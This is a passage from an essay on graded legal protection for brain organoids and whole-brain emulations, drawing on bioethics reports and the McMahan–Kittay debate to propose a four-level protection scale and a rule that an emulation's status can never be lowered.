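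For now, graded protection would rely mostly on guidance. Among its nine recommendations, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics asks tissue banks, funders and regulators to agree on what sentience means for organoids and which features may indicate it. It also recommends that research institutions record every organoid project and that tissue banks refuse to supply foreign projects that British law or accepted ethical standards would not allow. Consent forms, it says, should tell donors that their tissue may be used for organoids when researchers can realistically foresee that use.

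The working group also suggests what might trigger a compulsory extra review. The triggers include tissue as complex as the brain of a human or a protected animal, a connection that lets the tissue interact with its surroundings, implantation into an animal at an early stage of development, and the purpose of the research, such as reproducing pain. The last trigger would be especially useful for emulations, because it is much easier for an inspector to check a research plan than to tell what is happening in an emulation's mind.

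The report mentions a Swiss company, FinalSpark, that rents remote access to living neural cultures for about $1,000 a month. Its customers don't have to disclose what they plan to do. A company could easily rent out emulated brain regions in the same way, so a duty to record projects should cover its customers.

### Graded rules for organoids

Koplin and Savulescu (2020) propose an unusually definite threshold in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*. They would apply ordinary tissue rules until an organoid resembles the brain of a fetus at 20 weeks. They chose 20 weeks to be cautious, since some estimates put the start of consciousness at around 25 weeks. Beyond that point, researchers would have to follow rules much like the Three Rs and show that the expected benefits outweigh the harm. If an organoid could interact with its surroundings, researchers would also have to screen it for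 advanced abilities and normally meet any needs that came with them.

More recent proposals are also graded. *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research*, by the Asia Pacific Neuroethics Working Group (2026), suggests reviewing work on any plausible "sentience candidate" roughly as committees now review work on sentient animals. Experts wouldn't first have to agree that the organoid feels anything. But restrictions would be proportionate, and organoids with no plausible sign of sentience would be exempt.

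*Beyond mimicry* (2026) recommends three levels of monitoring for organoids. Researchers would check today's organoids for signs of stressed tissue, look for pain-like responses and stress hormones in more complex ones, and test the most advanced for learning and preferences. Some of these checks would work poorly on software. An emulation has stress hormones only if its makers included them, so a host could pass the hormone check by leaving them out.

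Huang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The precautionary principle and the ethical governance of human brain organoid research*, also favour graded rules that change as evidence improves, but they warn that similarity to a brain is limited evidence of consciousness. The warning matters most for the visual cortex, which may closely resemble part of a conscious brain without being conscious. China's 2025 guidelines, which the Nuffield report describes, call for researchers to monitor organoids' electrical activity for signs of consciousness but set no numerical limits.

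The closest existing rules for the part-human mouse are in British guidance from 2011 on animals containing human material. Most such experiments need only an ordinary animal licence. An experiment that might make an animal's brain work in a more "human-like" way also needs scrutiny by experts, although nobody has defined "human-like". For monkeys and apes, the guidance lists relevant facts such as the proportion of human cells, where they go in the brain and how early they arrive. In living animals, the skull also limits how much human brain tissue can be added. Jackson reports that an implanted organoid would probably have at most 0.5 per cent as many cells as an adult human brain. An emulated mouse has no skull, so a company could keep adding human cortex for as long as it could pay for the computing.

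### McMahan, Kittay and the comparison with animals

These rules all tie protection to what the tissue can feel or do. Applied to people, that idea is far more controversial.

The American philosopher Jeff McMahan defends a version of it in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). He thinks beings with enough self-awareness and rationality are equals, and that killing any of them is equally wrong. Below that level, how wrong it is to kill a being depends on how good its future would be and how strongly its present mind is connected to that future. A being that hardly remembers or anticipates anything therefore has a weaker interest in staying alive. McMahan is more reluctant to discount pain, and Jackson quotes his remark that it is less intuitive to think a cow's suffering matters less than the same suffering in a person.

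Philosophers often support this kind of view by comparing animals with severely disabled humans, roughly as follows:

1. Most people think that killing a human is far worse than killing a pig.
2. If the reason is that humans can reason and plan, it doesn't apply to every human, since some have such severe cognitive disabilities that they can do neither better than a pig can.
3. If the reason is simply that humans belong to our species, it looks arbitrary, like favouring a race.
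4. So people should treat animals better, or accept that some humans have weaker claims than others.

Peter Singer and others use the argument mainly to improve the treatment of animals. McMahan thinks common beliefs about both groups need to change.

Eva Feder Kittay, an American philosopher whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, rejects the comparison. In *At the Margins of Moral Personhood* (2005) she argues that people's equal status comes from their relationships with others. Everyone is "some mother's child", and someone has had to care for every person who survives infancy. She likens the human community to a family, where a child doesn't have to pass a test to belong.

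Kittay also objects to making the comparison at all, because philosophers who make it often know little about the people they describe. Sesha doesn't speak, but she loves music and shows great affection for people she knows, which a list of her missing abilities would leave out. The comparison is also dangerous, because governments have used supposed mental inferiority to justify locking disabled people up, sterilising them and, in Nazi Germany, murdering them. Campaigners for pigs don't need the comparison, since pigs' ability to suffer is reason enough to protect them.

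McMahan can raise the serious objection that a family tie gives Kittay special reasons to care for Sesha but doesn't explain why a stranger must treat Sesha as an equal. The danger of the comparison is a very good reason for a legislature not to rank people by ability, because officials would apply the ranking with far less care than a philosopher does. But the danger doesn't show that the comparison's premises are false. In practice, American constitutional law is closer to Kittay's view. Nicholas Romeo, the resident of Pennhurst, had the mental capacity of a toddler and still had constitutional rights, which no court has given a pig.

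#### A damaged adult

Suppose a fault leaves the bookkeeper unable to plan ahead or remember anything for more than a minute. She still enjoys music and is pleased when her father rings.

On McMahan's view, her pain would matter as much as before, but deleting her would probably be less wrong than deleting her healthy self. A repair might give her many good years. But her present mind has so little connection to those years that on his account her interest in reaching them is also weaker, just when she most needs the repair. He could reply that the wishes she had before the fault still count.

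Kittay's view implies that the bookkeeper keeps her full status and needs more care, but it is unclear whether Kittay's human community includes emulations. The bookkeeper's father still treats her as his daughter, so her case is fairly strong. The part-human mouse has no such relationship. McMahan's view deals with the mouse much better, because if the mouse developed a human-like mind, it would have the same claims as any other being with that mind, whatever its species.

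### A sample scale

A legislature could base an emulation's protection on its human origin or its abilities, whichever protects it more. A scale built this way might have four levels.

| Level | What puts an emulation here | What the host must do |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment | A small part of a brain with no plausible sign of feeling, if a tribunal agrees before it first runs | Register the scan it came from, record every edit and connection, and admit inspectors |
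| Possible subject | Working pain circuits, two-way contact with a real or virtual body, activity as complex as a waking brain's, or an experiment meant to cause distress | Get independent approval, use the least harmful method, never cause severe suffering, and accept lawsuits by outsiders |
| Protected person | A copy of most of a human brain, or any emulation that seems to be aware of its own future, if it can't make decisions even with help | Never delete it or use it in harmful research, repair it, let it develop, and deal with an independent representative |
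| Self-governing person | An emulated adult, or anyone else who can make decisions with help | Respect her refusals, and her rights to sue, make contracts and move to another host |

An emulation would need only one sign of feeling to count as a possible subject, since requiring every sign would let a host avoid the rules by leaving one out. If the evidence is unclear, the emulation should get the higher level of protection. Koplin and Savulescu similarly want researchers to err on the side of generosity. Another reason, from Jackson, is that researchers would have an incentive not to find out more if ignorance justified treating something as non-sentient.

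Caution can also do harm. Jackson cites the philosopher Tomasz Żuradzki, who points out that regulators can err by allowing research on beings with a high moral status or by forbidding it on beings without one. The second mistake can deprive patients of a treatment. That harm is modest when a fragment is classed as a possible subject, because the research can usually continue after a review, but much greater when something is classed as a protected person, because harmful research on it must end. A tribunal should therefore require better evidence before it classes a modified mouse as a protected person.

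#### The four cases

The emulated visual cortex would at first be classed as a fragment, if the tribunal agreed. If the laboratory later connected it to a virtual body, it would be reclassified as a possible subject. A general ban on deleting emulations of human brains would need an exception for fragments, or the laboratory could never erase a failed model.

The man without memories would be a self-governing person from his first day. Human patients who lose their memories keep their legal rights, and he could use supported decision-making while he learns about his old life.

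The baby would be a protected person. The company would have to leave the baby's ability to learn switched on, because otherwise it could never reach the next level. At the $2 an hour for hardware in the labour example, eighteen years would cost about $315,000, excluding care. Nobody should start such an emulation without that money and people willing to bring it up. If the money runs out, the host of last resort should take over.

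The mouse would be a possible subject. If it began to prepare for future needs in ways the unmodified mouse never did, the company would have to stop the experiment and ask the tribunal whether the mouse was now a protected person. Jackson mentions a suggestion that enhanced animals might have to retire to sanctuaries. An emulated mouse would need a suitable virtual world and somebody to pay for it.

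### Damaging a mind to save money

Separate laws for people and animals would tempt hosts to mislabel emulations, and a scale like this would also tempt them to lower someone's abilities. Suppose it costs $3 an hour to provide the bookkeeper with an adviser, hearings and a complaints service, but only ten cents an hour to meet the rules for a possible subject. If her level depended only on what she can do now, the host could save more than $25,000 a year by damaging her until she no longer qualified as a person. It might remove her sense of her own future but keep her skill with accounts, so her customers might not notice.

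The obvious remedy is a rule that an emulation's status can never be lowered. The damaged bookkeeper would then keep her rights, and she would cost the host more because she would need a representative and repairs. The host should also face prosecution for the injury.

That rule would not stop a host from damaging a copy *before* starting it. The host could edit the bookkeeper's stored state and then claim the new emulation had never had the missing abilities. Koplin and Savulescu would similarly let researchers use gene editing to reduce an organoid's capacity for consciousness. This seems right for tissue that has never been conscious, because nobody loses anything and it may prevent suffering. But a stored state records a person who had those abilities and may expect to wake up with them. The law should therefore assign a level of protection according to what the scan or stored state would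 support if run faithfully.

Dementia research would be a hard case for this rule. Scientists might want to slowly reproduce Alzheimer's disease in an emulated adult. She could agree at the start, but the experiment would gradually destroy her ability to withdraw. The rule would block the experiment, and patients would lose some of its possible benefits, although scientists could still study the disease in emulated brain fragments.

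A host could also get the same result by using a cheap scan or a crude model. Linssen and Koene suggest that a minimum standard of fidelity could work like a human right, and that hosts might be liable for faults in the upload or damage from running someone at too low a fidelity. They worry that poorer people will otherwise live with mental impairments that richer people can avoid. A minimum standard would prevent some of that harm, but it would raise the price, so some people could not afford emulation. Public funding would be a better answer than allowing defective copies, and anyone already running below the standard should get repairs without losing any rights.

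### Should status ever fall?

An emulation could also lose status without anyone intending it. If a bad update left the bookkeeper unable to make decisions, a scale based on present abilities would take away her right to sue when she had most reason to use it. Under the rule against reduction, she would keep all her rights and gain the protections of someone who needs a representative. Her representative could sue for her, and she could decide for herself again whenever she was able to.

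One objection is the expense of caring for someone who will never recover. Sandberg fears that early scanning may produce many such people. But a permanent status doesn't require the same treatment for ever. In 1993 Britain's House of Lords allowed doctors to stop feeding Anthony Bland, who was permanently unconscious after the Hillsborough stadium disaster, because the treatment no longer benefited him. The judges didn't have to decide that he had stopped being a person. A tribunal could similarly let a host suspend an emulation who will never be conscious again, and storing her would be cheap.

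A more difficult objection is that regulators will make mistakes. A tribunal might classify a mouse emulation as a protected person because of a faulty test, and an absolute rule would make that error permanent. Hosts would then fight every promotion and avoid experiments that might reveal new abilities. The law should let a tribunal correct a classification if the emulation never had the ability in question, but not if it had the ability and lost it. Hosts would naturally claim that a lost ability had never existed, so they should have to prove this with records made before the emulation first ran and kept by someone else.

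McMahan could still object that the rule is inconsistent. Suppose two emulations now have identical mouse minds, though one used to be the bookkeeper and a laboratory built the other from mouse scans. If protection should depend on what a being is like, they deserve the same protection, but the rule gives only the former bookkeeper a lawyer and a claim to repair. Part of the answer is that the bookkeeper's former self had wishes about her future and has been wronged, while the mouse has lost nothing. The other part is that the rule deters hosts from damaging emulations like her, which they would have a reason to do if damage reduced what they owed.
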